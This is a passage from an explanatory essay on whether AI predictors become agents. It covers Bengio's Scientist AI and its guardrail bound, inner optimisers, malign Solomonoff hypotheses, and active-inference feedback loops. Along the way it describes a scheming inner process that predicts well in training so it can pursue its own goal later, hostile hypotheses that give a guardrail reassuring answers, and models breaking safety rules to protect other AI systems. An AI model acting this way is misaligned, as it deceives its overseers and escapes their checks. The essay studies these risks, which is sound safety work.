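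The oracle also has to be myopic, or it could use an answer people do read to make later questions easier. The lock has to work too, since a system that could affect the world through its hardware would have influence even when nobody read its answer. With two oracles, people may read one's answer while the other's is locked away, and the answer they read could make the locked one come true.

### Learning from answers that already exist

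The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues that ordinary training data offers similar protection. His essay *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* distinguishes prediction from "postdiction", guessing something that has already happened. A language model learns by postdiction because its training text already exists. Seizing more computers next week would not improve its current guess about the next word, so training does not push it towards seeking power.

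Byrnes thinks brains learn mostly by postdiction as well. When someone opens a parcel expecting a book and finds a screwdriver, the error is about light that has already reached the eye. Learning from a prediction about the future takes deliberate effort. To learn from a wrong guess about when her train would arrive, a passenger would have to recall exactly what she believed an hour earlier and ask how she should have reasoned then. Even so, a system that keeps correcting its postdictions gradually becomes good at forecasting.

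The training method also affects whether a network learns to corrupt the record of its errors. Suppose a pattern of computations happened to disturb nearby memory cells and corrupt that record. Trial and error would keep and refine the pattern because it lowered the measured error. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how each internal setting contributed to the error through the network's intended operations. It doesn't account for physical side effects, so it is as likely to discard the pattern as to keep it.

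These protections weaken if people act on a model's predictions and the results reach its data. In one of Byrnes's examples, investors secretly watch a model that tracks share prices. They buy when it repeatedly predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its predictions of a fall are wrong more often than its predictions of a rise, so it gradually stops predicting falls. Byrnes suggests either not acting on the predictions or giving the model data on what the investors did, so that it can learn the real cause of the rise.

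He expresses only "slight optimism", without proof, about the part of a larger system that models the world. He expects the larger system, which plans and acts, to be dangerous by default.

### Imitating agents without being one

*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) proposes that a model that becomes good enough at predicting text will simulate the processes that produced the text, including its writers' thinking. The characters it simulates may have goals, but the model need not share them. On this account, a language model could write a convincing plea for its own survival without having a stake in the outcome. Similarly, the hero of an adventure story would be better off without enemies, but an accurate model keeps supplying them because such stories contain enemies.

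Bereska and Gavves take the "prediction orthogonality hypothesis" from janus, a pseudonymous author. According to this hypothesis, a model trained to predict can simulate agents that pursue any goal with any degree of skill. The aim of predicting well is, on this view, separate from the aims of whoever the model is predicting.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay about building AI that people can correct and shut down, gives a reason to think that a model whose forecasts always match the evidence would have no aims beyond the current forecast. To pursue another goal, the model would have to shift its probabilities away from what the evidence supports. A model working towards a bank's failure, for instance, would have to make failure sound more likely than it was, which would show up as a systematic error.

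The argument has a gap when several forecasts would each come true if published, because a model could choose among them without error. The essay deals with this by assuming that its ideal predictor does not choose among them. It also warns that a model without goals can still write dangerous instructions if the context calls for them.

A model no longer counts as a predictor after later training on human ratings, and this training can end the separation between the model and its characters. Bereska and Gavves describe this training as creating an agent on top of the simulator. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* notes that OpenAI found GPT-4's probabilities less reliable after such training, though this alone doesn't show that the model had acquired goals.

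Researchers also disagree about how dangerous a pure imitator could be. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a good imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained control over everyone else, so a system that did so would be imitating people very poorly. A model writing a story about a machine that conquers the world would not produce a working plan either, because human authors don't know how to write one.

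Bengio, Cohen and colleagues are more worried in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), although Michael Cohen is an author of both papers. They note that a system with ordinary human drives could still run as many copies that communicate far faster than people do. One faithful imitation of a person might be harmless, while thousands working together might not be. *AI Safety* suggests that imitated drives may explain why some current models break safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though this doesn't serve the user's goal.

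### What Scientist AI would learn

Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, aims to train a predictor without teaching it to imitate or please people. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that an assistant trained to please learns to care about the consequences of its outputs, whereas Scientist AI would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The 2025 paper set out the plan without equations, and Bengio and colleagues formalized it mathematically in July 2026.

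Training uses a fixed dataset of factual observations and communication acts. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the result of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which reports that a particular source said something at a particular time. If the Flat Earth Society's website says the Earth is accelerating upwards, the dataset records that the society said so in 2025. Similarly, "Hello!" is recorded as someone saying hello.

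A language model trained on a blackmailer's letter gets practice at writing blackmail. Scientist AI would learn only that someone wrote the letter, and would have to explain why. This process is called contextualisation.

Most of what people know comes from other people, so a system trained on records of that knowledge might learn a lot about what people say but little about what is true. To prevent this, the design includes a component called the Explainer, which proposes explanations for each record. Whenever a source asserts something, the Explainer must include the possibility that the assertion is true. If a bank announces that it is solvent, for example, the bank may be solvent or its managers may be hiding losses. The predictor assigns probabilities to these explanations, and training corrects the probabilities according to how well each explanation fits the rest of the data.

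Bengio and colleagues expect facts to prevail over other explanations because one fact can explain many statements by unconnected sources. They say this premise still needs testing.

The predictor is trained to match a Bayesian posterior, which is the result of updating a prior on the data. The prior, P₀, assigns a probability to every causal model of the world that the system can express, giving more to models with shorter descriptions. If Dₙ is the dataset, the correct probability of y given x is Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ). The training objective is zero when the predictor gives the correct probability for every x and y, and positive otherwise.

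The prior and the data therefore determine every answer. According to the 2025 paper, more computing power should bring the system closer to the single solution, making it both safer and more accurate. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior "honest" because no goal affects its answers. Those answers can still be wrong if the data are poor.

### Keeping consequences out of training

Consequence-invariant training restricts how developers reach that target. No part of the process may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects its answers have once people use them. This rule covers both predicted and observed effects, and it also applies when developers choose which saved version to keep. Developers may add later observations to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it, which leaves open whether a series of training runs would reintroduce feedback from those effects.

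Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version based on symmetry. They consider relabellings of future events that leave the past and every prior probability unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that will be tossed tomorrow. Training is consequence-invariant if no such relabelling affects it. A training process that favoured predictors whose answers led to heads would fail this test, because after the swap it would favour those whose answers led to tails.

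The paper's worked example is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, and the forecast of each step affects which way it goes. If left and right are otherwise equivalent, an invariant predictor that pushes the marker right when it stands at −3 must push it left equally hard when it stands at +3. It therefore can't steer the marker towards +5 from both sides. But it can steer the marker towards 0, because a pull towards the centre stays the same when left and right are swapped, an exception noted in the paper.

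The exception may matter for steering that makes forecasts more accurate. In the symmetrical bank example, the program can score better by moving its forecast away from 50% in either direction, and that incentive stays the same if failure and survival are swapped. Symmetry alone therefore does not seem to exclude such steering. The plain rule does, because it forbids selecting predictors by their errors after deployment. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the rule and the symmetry to future work.

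### Treating a published forecast as an intervention

A predictor that ignored its own influence would often be wrong. The 2025 paper suggested asking about an imagined world without the AI's influence, which has the same drawback as the counterfactual oracle. The 2026 version uses questions about the real world and treats the release of a forecast as an intervention, which in the study of causation means setting something from outside.

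Suppose a newspaper prints a program's forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of failing. A reader can infer that the program probably has bad news about the bank, and also that depositors are about to panic. If a prankster had forced the presses to print 90%, depositors would still panic, but the figure would not be evidence about the bank's books. Scientist AI must treat its own forecasts as the reader would treat the prankster's. Supposing that a forecast is published may change its estimates of the future, but not of the past.

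The predictor can then state the bank's chance of failing for each figure the newspaper might print. A separate program, called the scaffold, uses these answers to look for a self-consistent forecast. In the version of the bank run with self-consistent forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%, the scaffold has to choose one. The outcome still depends on this choice, but the scaffold's criteria must be explicit and open to audit. One permitted criterion is to prefer the forecast that makes harm least likely, in which case the scaffold would choose 10%.

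The scaffold also has a guardrail that uses the predictor to compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. If the bank has a 10% chance of failing when the newspaper prints nothing, the log-odds are about −2.2. Printing the 90% forecast would raise them to about +2.2, an increase of 4.4, while printing the 10% forecast would leave them unchanged. The guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more, which works only where withholding the answer is safe.

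### The bound on dangerous predictors

Real training only approximates the posterior, so it could still produce a predictor whose errors cause harm. Bengio and colleagues fix a harmful event and call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its answers would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a limit the designers have set. They prove that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

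Both factors are defined by grouping predictors into narrow bands of training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a band. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band, and training could multiply the share by at most a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

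The proof takes a few lines, since it only adds up the bands. The difficult part is showing that both factors are small, and the paper gives arguments for this but no proof.

They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In their example, the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

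Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure depends entirely on that assumption. If a single internal feature caused a predictor to underrate the harm in every exchange, and one predictor in a thousand had that feature, the dangerous share would be about one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in the paper's appendix. The argument for rarity can fail if a predictor can easily vary the dangerous errors without much effect on its training error.

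The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariance. Training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause, so training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident, for example if they happened to respond to it in some distinctive way. This argument makes a large C_bad less likely but does not quantify it.

According to the paper, neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Sampling is also hard where it matters most, because a randomly initialised network almost never has the low error of a useful predictor.

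The wider safety case needs two more assumptions. One is that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to make the posterior harmful. The other is that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. The safety of each answer doesn't guarantee this, since many small risks can add up. The paper also gives a weaker result that doesn't assume C_bad is small. With enough computing power the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe, the predictor eventually will be too.

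### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound covers a single predictor. It doesn't cover interacting predictors or agents that developers build around a predictor. The authors accept that a whole system may be an agent even if its predictor is not, and that people could deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm. The bound also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, or the choice of which event counts as harmful, which the authors leave to people. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues more broadly that the plan neglects what would happen if it succeeded, and would run into the same alignment failures as agents.

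Contextualisation so far has a list of requirements but no completed algorithm. Someone would have to build a system to turn most of what people have written into records of who said what. If the system recorded a false claim as a fact, training would treat the claim as true. Developers also could not start from an existing language model, because the design excludes models that have already learned to imitate people. Experiments that fine-tune such a model could provide evidence about the approach, but the safety argument would not apply to the resulting model.

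The design also addresses only part of the problem of hidden knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues describe the standard example, in which a model learns to predict what cameras will show. If someone tampers with the cameras, the model may correctly predict the false picture without reporting what is really happening. Scientist AI lets people ask whether a statement is true instead of what a camera would show or a person would say. It also requires the explanations behind an answer to be in sentences and checks them against each other, but a network could hold knowledge in a form that no sentence captures.

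In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says the predictor may withhold what it knows but will not lie. If so, people could trust a confident answer, but an uncertain one would not prove that the system lacked the relevant knowledge.

### Could a predictor contain an optimiser?

Even if training never rewards influence, it might produce a predictor that contains an inner optimiser, meaning a goal-directed process. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect one, which is that good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to and which lines of thought to follow. A process that makes those decisions well has the goal of predicting accurately, and it might try to take control of more resources because they would help it do that.

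Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process would have learned only about effects inside the computation. To choose between actions, it needs a model of what they do. In the simpler model, an action affects the rest of the calculation, and nothing after the calculation ends matters. In a more complicated model, the action also changes a physical computer on Earth, and through it the outside world. The simpler model fits everything the process has experienced, because computers are built so that a calculation has no visible effect on the world until it finishes. A process that favours simple explanations would have no reason to adopt the complicated model, and so no reason to look for ways to affect the outside world.

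Cohen and Hutter argue that the complicated model would need extra information even if a good predictor already knows a lot about Earth, including its computers. Knowing what happens on Earth is different from knowing what would happen if the process acted differently. To compare its options, the process would have to connect each possible action to what it knows about the world, and there is nothing in its experience from which it could learn how.

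This reply applies better to a system that imitates text than to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to predict the consequences of releasing its own forecasts. They also suggest setting up small situations in which forecasts change outcomes, so that the data contain examples. The predictor must therefore represent a link between its outputs and the world, which is a large part of what Cohen and Hutter say an inner process would lack. That process would have less left to learn, though it would still have to connect its internal choices to that link.

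In a more worrying scenario, the inner process already has its own goal and predicts well during training only so that it can act on that goal later. Cohen and Hutter argue that training would tend to gradually remove such a process. Some other part of the network has to do the predicting, and during training the scheming process only approves the result, which a fixed signal could do equally well. Since the process adds nothing to accuracy and training keeps adjusting the network, it would probably degrade or be replaced by something useful. They admit that this is "not a knockdown argument".

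A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that training might produce deceptive models because they are simple, even if it never rewards deception. Byrnes replied that a model unable to plan in the real world should be simpler still, and would be just as good at predicting existing text. The commenter answered that planning may be a by-product of abilities that prediction needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching through strategies. Byrnes disagreed, but without much confidence.

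Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor must make many errors that fit together, whatever their source, and that such predictors are rare. They do not try to rule out an inner optimiser, which is a single cause that could produce all those errors at once. If a small change can turn a good predictor into a scheming one, scheming predictors may be much more common than a count of the necessary errors suggests. R_shell therefore depends on the same unsettled question about simplicity.

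### Hypotheses that describe agents

A predictor has to consider many possible explanations of its data, and some may involve agents with aims. The best-known version of this worry concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealised prediction rule that gives a weight to every possible computer program. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor discards the programs that don't reproduce the data so far and uses the rest to forecast.

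Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that some of the surviving programs might be hostile. A short program can generate a whole universe, which may contain intelligent beings. They might work out that predictors elsewhere use their universe as a hypothesis, and arrange for it to produce the data one of those predictors has seen. Once the predictor gave their universe substantial weight, they could insert an error when it would most serve their plans. For example, a program that had matched every known fact about banks might then give one false forecast. The predictor would pass on the error without having any goal of its own.

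Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a program would get much weight. The beings would have to pick out our world from all the worlds worth influencing, and then the place in it that the data come from. A program could make the same selections directly, without the beings. If describing the beings and their scheme took 30 extra bits, the hostile program would have about a billionth of the weight of the direct one. The strength of this reply depends on how many bits the beings add, which nobody has calculated. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano himself thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the systems people will build.

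Byrnes considers people who suspect that they live in a simulation, a few of whom might try to break out of it. A predictor that modelled such a person in enough detail might carry out the steps of the attempted escape on its own hardware. He suggests that the system containing the predictor should avoid running detailed simulations of anyone who might be hostile, or run them only in a secure environment.

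Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without being such an agent. If a hypothesis about a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, it should appear in the Explainer's explanations. It should also raise the predicted chance of harm, which would make the guardrail withhold more answers.

That reply works if the hypothesis represents the agent's plans as harmful to people. In Christiano's scenario, the beings' universe might also produce reassuring answers to the guardrail's questions. The bound on dangerous predictors would not help, because it uses the posterior to estimate danger, and in this case the posterior would be wrong. Protection would have to come from a prior that gives such hypotheses very little weight, or from people who spot them in the explanations. The Solomonoff rule would need unlimited computing power, and nobody knows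 whether the approximations a real network learns would include such hypotheses.

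## The case that predictors become agents once their outputs return as inputs

Consequence-invariant training keeps the effects of a predictor's answers out of its score. But once the predictor is deployed, people act on its answers, and its developers collect their next training data from a world those answers have changed. Jan Kulveit, who leads an AI alignment research group at Charles University in Prague, argues that a predictor in this loop will gradually turn into something like an agent, even if nobody intends it.

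Jan Kulveit's argument rests on active inference, a neuroscience theory whose best-known advocate is Karl Friston. According to the theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and learns from the errors, and both perception and action reduce the mismatch between predictions and inputs. Kulveit told Daniel Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), that neuroscientists mostly accept this account of perception but disagree about whether it also explains action.

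### Perception and action in one formula

An agent receives an observation, o, and has to infer the hidden state of the world, s, that caused it. Its model gives o a probability, p(o), before it arrives. Afterwards, Bayes's rule gives the exact answer about s, written p(s | o). Working out that answer means adding up over every state the world could be in, which usually takes too long, so the agent settles for an approximate belief, q(s). Its variational free energy is

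F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the approximate belief is from the exact answer. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The second term, the surprise, is larger when the observation was less probable. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that F is useful because an agent can calculate it from its approximate belief and its model without doing the full sum.

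Suppose a woman comes home in winter and thinks there is an 80% chance that her heating is on. The room feels warm nine times in ten with the heating on and two times in ten with it off, so she gives warmth a probability of 76% and cold 24%. The room feels cold. Her free energy is now the divergence of her belief from the exact answer plus her surprise at the cold. If she kept her 80% belief, it would be about 1.89. Given the cold, the exact probability that the heating is on is one in three, and adopting it removes the divergence and leaves only her surprise, about 1.43. She can't reduce that surprise by thinking, but she can turn the heating on. Once the room feels warm, her surprise is −ln 0.76, or about 0.27.

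Perception lowered the first term by changing her belief. Action changed the observation to one with a higher p(o).

The calculation uses her expectation of warmth, not any liking for it. If she had lived for years in an unheated house and gave cold a probability of 76%, the same formula would favour opening a window.

The theory also has to explain how a prediction moves a limb. Kulveit suggests imagining a muscle that can't contract and only reports its position, like a sense organ. If the brain predicts a contraction of 0.75 and the muscle reports 0.6, the brain has made a prediction error. If the muscle then gains some ability to move towards the predicted value, the same signal becomes a command, and little else in the brain has to change.

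Filan objected that an agent could reduce the wrong error. For example, someone who predicts seeing a cup in her hand could look at a photograph of her hand holding the cup. Kulveit replied that photographs rarely fool all the senses at once, but that people might fall into such traps more often if convincing illusions were easy to make. A machine that could edit its own camera feed could easily make such illusions.

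### How an expectation works as a want

Variational free energy applies to an observation that has already arrived. To choose between plans, an agent has to evaluate observations it might receive later. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives a standard form of the expected free energy of a plan π at a single moment:

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)] + E[H(P(o | s))].

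The first term is risk. Q(o | π) is what the agent predicts it will observe if it follows the plan, and P(o) is its prior preference, a fixed expectation of what it will observe. Suppose the woman's prior preference gives warmth a probability of 95%. If she expects to feel warm 95% of the time in a coat and 20% of the time without one, the risk is zero with the coat and about 1.91 without it. The second term is ambiguity, the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe even if it knew the hidden state. A walk through fog is ambiguous because the same street corner could look many different ways.

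A prior preference is an expectation that the agent doesn't revise when it turns out wrong, as it would an ordinary forecast. The agent can remove the mismatch only by acting, so the expectation works as a want. Kulveit gives the example of body temperature. Evolution fixed the temperature a person's body expects, so she can't get used to a body temperature of 30°C. Over time she also learns that she wears a sweater on cold days, and this learned belief starts to work as a goal too.

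Levine shows that prior preferences can express any utility function that is bounded and depends only on observations. The utility of an observation is the logarithm of its preferred probability. The formula therefore doesn't determine a machine's goal, which could be to keep a room warm or to make a bank fail.

The sum of risk and ambiguity can also be written as the expected surprise measured against the preference, minus the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state. Because expected information gain counts in a plan's favour, any agent of this kind has some reason to explore, whatever it prefers. Kiefer also discusses a claim by Friston and others that when all plans are equally risky, minimising expected free energy amounts to maximising empowerment, which would be a general drive for control. But this claim applies to systems that already choose plans by this formula,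 and the loss that developers use to train a model on text contains no plans and no reward for information.

Whether a predictor wants anything depends largely on where P(o) comes from. Kiefer notes that many simulations specify it separately from the model that makes predictions, while other versions of the theory use one model for both. If P(o) is separate, a system could learn to predict very well and still want nothing until someone added a preference. If one model serves both purposes, the system's learned expectations already act as weak preferences.

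*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) derives perception and action from a single divergence, without using expected free energy. An organism's predictions must still satisfy the constraint that its future sensations match the steady state of a living body, and this constraint functions as a preference.

### Why not sit in a dark room?

It seems that an agent that only avoided surprise could find a dark, silent room and stay there, but people and animals don't do this. *The Problems with Prediction* divides this objection into three questions: whether the theory really implies that an agent should stay in the room, whether it can explain play and exploration, and whether it still has any content once those questions are answered.

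*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that a dark room offers little variety but can still be surprising, because surprise depends on what the agent expects, given its model. A person who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty receives very simple sensory input but is still surprised. A dark room would not surprise animals that evolved to live in caves.

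Friston's reply works only if something stops a person from learning to expect the dark room. Suppose a woman's model spreads nearly all its probability evenly over a hundred ordinary scenes, such as a street or an office, and gives a dark, silent room one chance in ten thousand. Each ordinary scene has a surprise of about 4.6 and the dark room has 9.2, so her surprise is lower outside. But if she keeps learning, she will come to expect the room after a week in it. Once she gives it a probability of 99%, its surprise falls to 0.01 and she has no reason to leave.

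The information theorist Christopher Thornton objected that the theory fits any behaviour if expectations can be chosen freely. He imagined four camera robots at a football ground that all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the image, and another does nothing. The third wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag. The fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees.

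Friston answered that in any given environment one model would have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. The philosopher Andy Clark doubted this, because a wood supports many kinds of animal and the theory doesn't pick out one as the best. Friston conceded that part of the principle is a tautology, because agents that stay in unsurprising states are, by definition, often in them. He compared it to natural selection.

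*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) criticises the appeal to fixed expectations. Hunger won't drive a surprise-minimising agent out of the dark room, because hunger in a room without food is easy to predict. If the agent leaves because it predicts that it doesn't linger in dark rooms, the theory can explain anything in the same way. It could say, for example, that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which the linguist Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty.

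They also ask why a thirsty person drinks instead of revising her prediction that she will drink, as people do when they are fasting or learn that the water is unsafe. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply in *Controlled Optimism* that the brain holds some predictions more confidently than others, and that this confidence can change. A hunger striker, for example, temporarily gives more weight to a political commitment than to signals from the stomach. In their account, the predictions that move people to act are optimistic. Even in a famine, someone expects adequate blood sugar and so goes looking for food.

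In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answer that a prediction counts as optimistic only if it matches what the person wants, so explaining action by optimistic predictions still relies on desires. They add that a man who predicts he will drink too much tonight may take less cash and ask his friends to watch him. If predictions moved people to fulfil them, his prediction would make him drink more.

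In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) rely on expected free energy instead. An agent that minimises surprise over a long future has to learn about the world now, so it leaves the room to explore. This explanation needs no special expectation about rooms, but it depends on how far ahead the agent looks, and Sun and Firestone point out that it can't easily explain a dying patient who takes one last exciting trip.

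The critics seem right that most of the motivation comes from fixed expectations. Friston and his colleagues have shown that a want can take the form of an expectation, but the want has to come from evolution, upbringing or a designer. Klein (2020) makes the complaint in general terms in *Predictive Processing*, saying that the theory officially has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals".

People dislike the dark room, which suggests that they have motives besides avoiding surprise, but a machine might have no other motive. Levine notes that if an agent's goal were simply its own prediction, it would minimise expected surprise by going to the most predictable place it could find. Kulveit agrees that without fixed priors an active inference system would by default try to make its environment more predictable. The bank forecaster does this when it prints 0% or 100% because a calm or ruined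 bank is easy to predict.

### Kulveit and Hadshar's argument about language models

In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) apply active inference to language models and state how confident they are in each step. In their account, a language model that simulates the writers of its training text is what neuroscientists call a generative model, one that can produce its own version of the input it expects. Training on text corresponds to perception. On this view, a language model has the perception half of an active inference system but lacks the action half.

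They first argue that language models already have actuators, a claim they call "confident, borderline obvious". A model's environment is text, which the model changes whenever people paste its answers into web pages, carry out its plans or adopt its phrasing. If schools everywhere used the same model, students might come to share its concepts. Software can also act on the model's outputs directly.

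Kulveit and Hadshar are "moderately confident" about the second step. In 2023 a model could affect the world of text but could hardly perceive its effects, because its training data dated from before its release. They list several ways to close the loop. Developers could update a model continually on live data, fine-tune it, or give it a faster memory, for example through access to the internet. They could also make successive models so alike that a later one can recognise an earlier one's text as its own. Developers have ordinary reasons to do some of this, since a model that keeps learning can keep up with events. The loop is a feature of the world around the model, so the same model could start in an open loop and later be in a closed one.

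In the last step, which they label "speculative", they expect models to learn more about themselves from seeing the results of their own outputs. They also expect a model's beliefs to make the world more like what the model believes. Before outputs return as inputs, training reduces prediction error only by improving the model. Afterwards, error can also fall because the world has come to resemble the model, and training can then favour the computations that caused this.

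In Kulveit and Hadshar's example, a model finds a very good way to explain a mathematical formula. Many people learn the explanation in conversation and repeat it in articles. The next model trains on those articles, which strengthens the same computation if the model has or discovers it. Kulveit and Hadshar say this doesn't mean the model will "want" anything, and that the process doesn't require intentions, instrumental goals or an agent. They describe a system of feedback loops that pull the model and the world towards each other.

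Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov are somewhat less cautious in a later paper, *Predictive Minds* (2023). They write that tighter loops could lead to "a drive to modify the world" without any deliberate effort to make models more agent-like. Kulveit told Filan that the more information flows through the loop, the more the result is "basically an agent".

Kenton and colleagues' test for agency helps reconcile these statements. A model whose settings no longer change would write the same explanation even if people stopped copying it, so it fails the test. The series of models, together with the training that links them, might pass, because later models would produce a different explanation if people began to copy that one instead. Similarly, the thermostat passes only when considered together with its designers. A drive that belongs to the series could change the world even if no single model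 had plans.

### What the loop would favour

The explanation example leaves out why an explanation would spread. Suppose two explanations of a formula are in use, and 60% of existing text uses the first. A model that has learned this gives the first 60% of the time. If people copy its answers at random, the first explanation will also appear 60% of the time in the next model's data. This is what we would expect from the retraction of *Predictors as Agents*.

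Now suppose the model always gives its likeliest answer, because users want a single explanation. If 30% of new text comes from the model and human writers keep to the old proportions, 72% of the text the next model trains on uses the first explanation. If human writers then adopt the proportions they read, the share rises to about 80% in the next round and 86% in the one after. By then the text is easier to predict. Uncertainty about which explanation will appear has fallen from 0.97 bits to 0.58, although no training run rewarded reducing it.

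This loop magnifies whatever was already common rather than searching for the easiest future to predict. If 60% of the text had used the second explanation, the second would have spread.

A loop can also favour influence itself. Suppose the model goes back to giving the first explanation 60% of the time, but people are twice as likely to repeat the second because it is catchier. The first then makes up only 43% of the copied answers and 55% of all new text. Over many rounds, if human writers follow what they read, the catchier explanation takes over whether or not it is better. This is more like a rumour spreading than an agent planning. The example supports Kulveit and Hadshar's claim that a closed loop can select for effects on the world, and their caveat that the model needn't want those effects.

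Their claim about self-knowledge is harder to assess. Kulveit compared a model trained on text to a person who sees the world only through hundreds of security cameras and doesn't know which figure on the screens is her. She could find out by waving. Filan pointed out that she could also look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit accepted that one can locate oneself without acting, but thought this would be slower and less reliable.

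Kulveit and colleagues also link the way language models make things up to the missing feedback loop. When a model invents an expert's name, the name becomes part of the text it reads next, and the model may treat it as evidence. They compare this to a psychiatric delusion in which people believe that someone else controls their movements. A system that had learned from the start which of its inputs it had caused might be less easily misled.

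A closed loop alone wouldn't give a model fixed priors. Kulveit told Filan that a model fresh from training on text has no real equivalent of them, though it might move reality slightly towards what it had learned. He thinks later training fixes some of a model's beliefs, for instance about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted that these beliefs are firmly fixed, since people can remove a large model's safety training for less than $100. Kulveit agreed that humans are quite different, because their fixed priors are present from birth and shape everything they learn.

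### How far the loop has closed by late 2026

While a model works on a task, its outputs affect its later inputs. Levine contrasts early chatbots, which answered a prompt and stopped, with later systems that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. A model that runs a faulty program reads the error message seconds later and changes the program. Many assistants also keep notes from one conversation for use in another.

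Filan argued that a loop existed even before this, since each word a language model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Kulveit accepted a similar point from a commenter on his essay with Hadshar, but compared this loop to a short-term memory that is never stored. The model's deepest assumptions about cause and effect come from the much larger body of training text, where it took no actions.

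Learning from consequences has also become part of training. Levine lists reinforcement learning on mathematical and programming tasks among the stages that developers have added in recent years. A model tries something, a program checks the result, and the outcome changes the model. But this training rewards success, so the model is no longer purely a predictor. This makes the 2023 forecast by Kulveit and colleagues hard to test. Models have become more agent-like as more of their outputs have returned as inputs, which fits the forecast, but developers were also training them to be agents. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to do this for commercial reasons. Testing their more distinctive claim, that prediction error alone would produce a drive to change the world, would require models without that extra training.

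Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three routes by which one model's outputs could feed into the next, each forming a tighter loop than the one before. In the loosest, models publish text and later models train on it, which is clearly happening. Levine's survey, for example, acknowledges help from AI collaborators and may end up in future training data. A tighter route is to fine-tune new versions on conversations with users, as several companies do. The tightest is continuous learning, where each exchange immediately updates the model. Most deployed models still don't learn this way, and their weights stay fixed between releases.

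The loosest route has had at least one visible effect: earlier models shaped what later ones said about themselves. Kulveit noted in 2024 that other companies' models often called themselves ChatGPT, as he would expect if they had learned about language models from text in which ChatGPT was the usual example. Those models were wrong about which model they were, so this is poor evidence that the loop improves self-knowledge. Experiments that deliberately train models on text about AI offer a more direct test.

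### When one predictor's effects train the next

The loosest route also creates a problem for consequence-invariant training. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add new observations to the dataset and train a new predictor. Suppose a newspaper publishes one predictor's forecasts about banks, and the next predictor learns from records that include what the banks and their depositors did next. Training can't reward the new predictor for its own effects because nobody has used it yet, so each training run satisfies the rule.

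The series of predictors may still select for influence. If both predictors tend to make the same kind of forecast, and the first one's forecasts made themselves true, that tendency will fit the second one's data unusually well. The second predictor then inherits the tendency because of how the first one's forecasts changed the world. The rule doesn't cover this case because it concerns only the effects of the predictor being trained, and the earlier predictor caused these effects.

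The symmetry-based version of the rule has a similar gap, because it covers only events still in the future, such as tomorrow's coin toss. By the time developers train the second predictor, that toss has happened and its result is in the data. Suppose a repeated event starts out as balanced as a coin toss, but its outcome depends on what people expect, and the first predictor happens to nudge it towards heads. The second learns from a record with more heads and may nudge it further. The process can settle on one result and keep producing it, even though it initially favoured neither and an accidental nudge the other way would have favoured tails.

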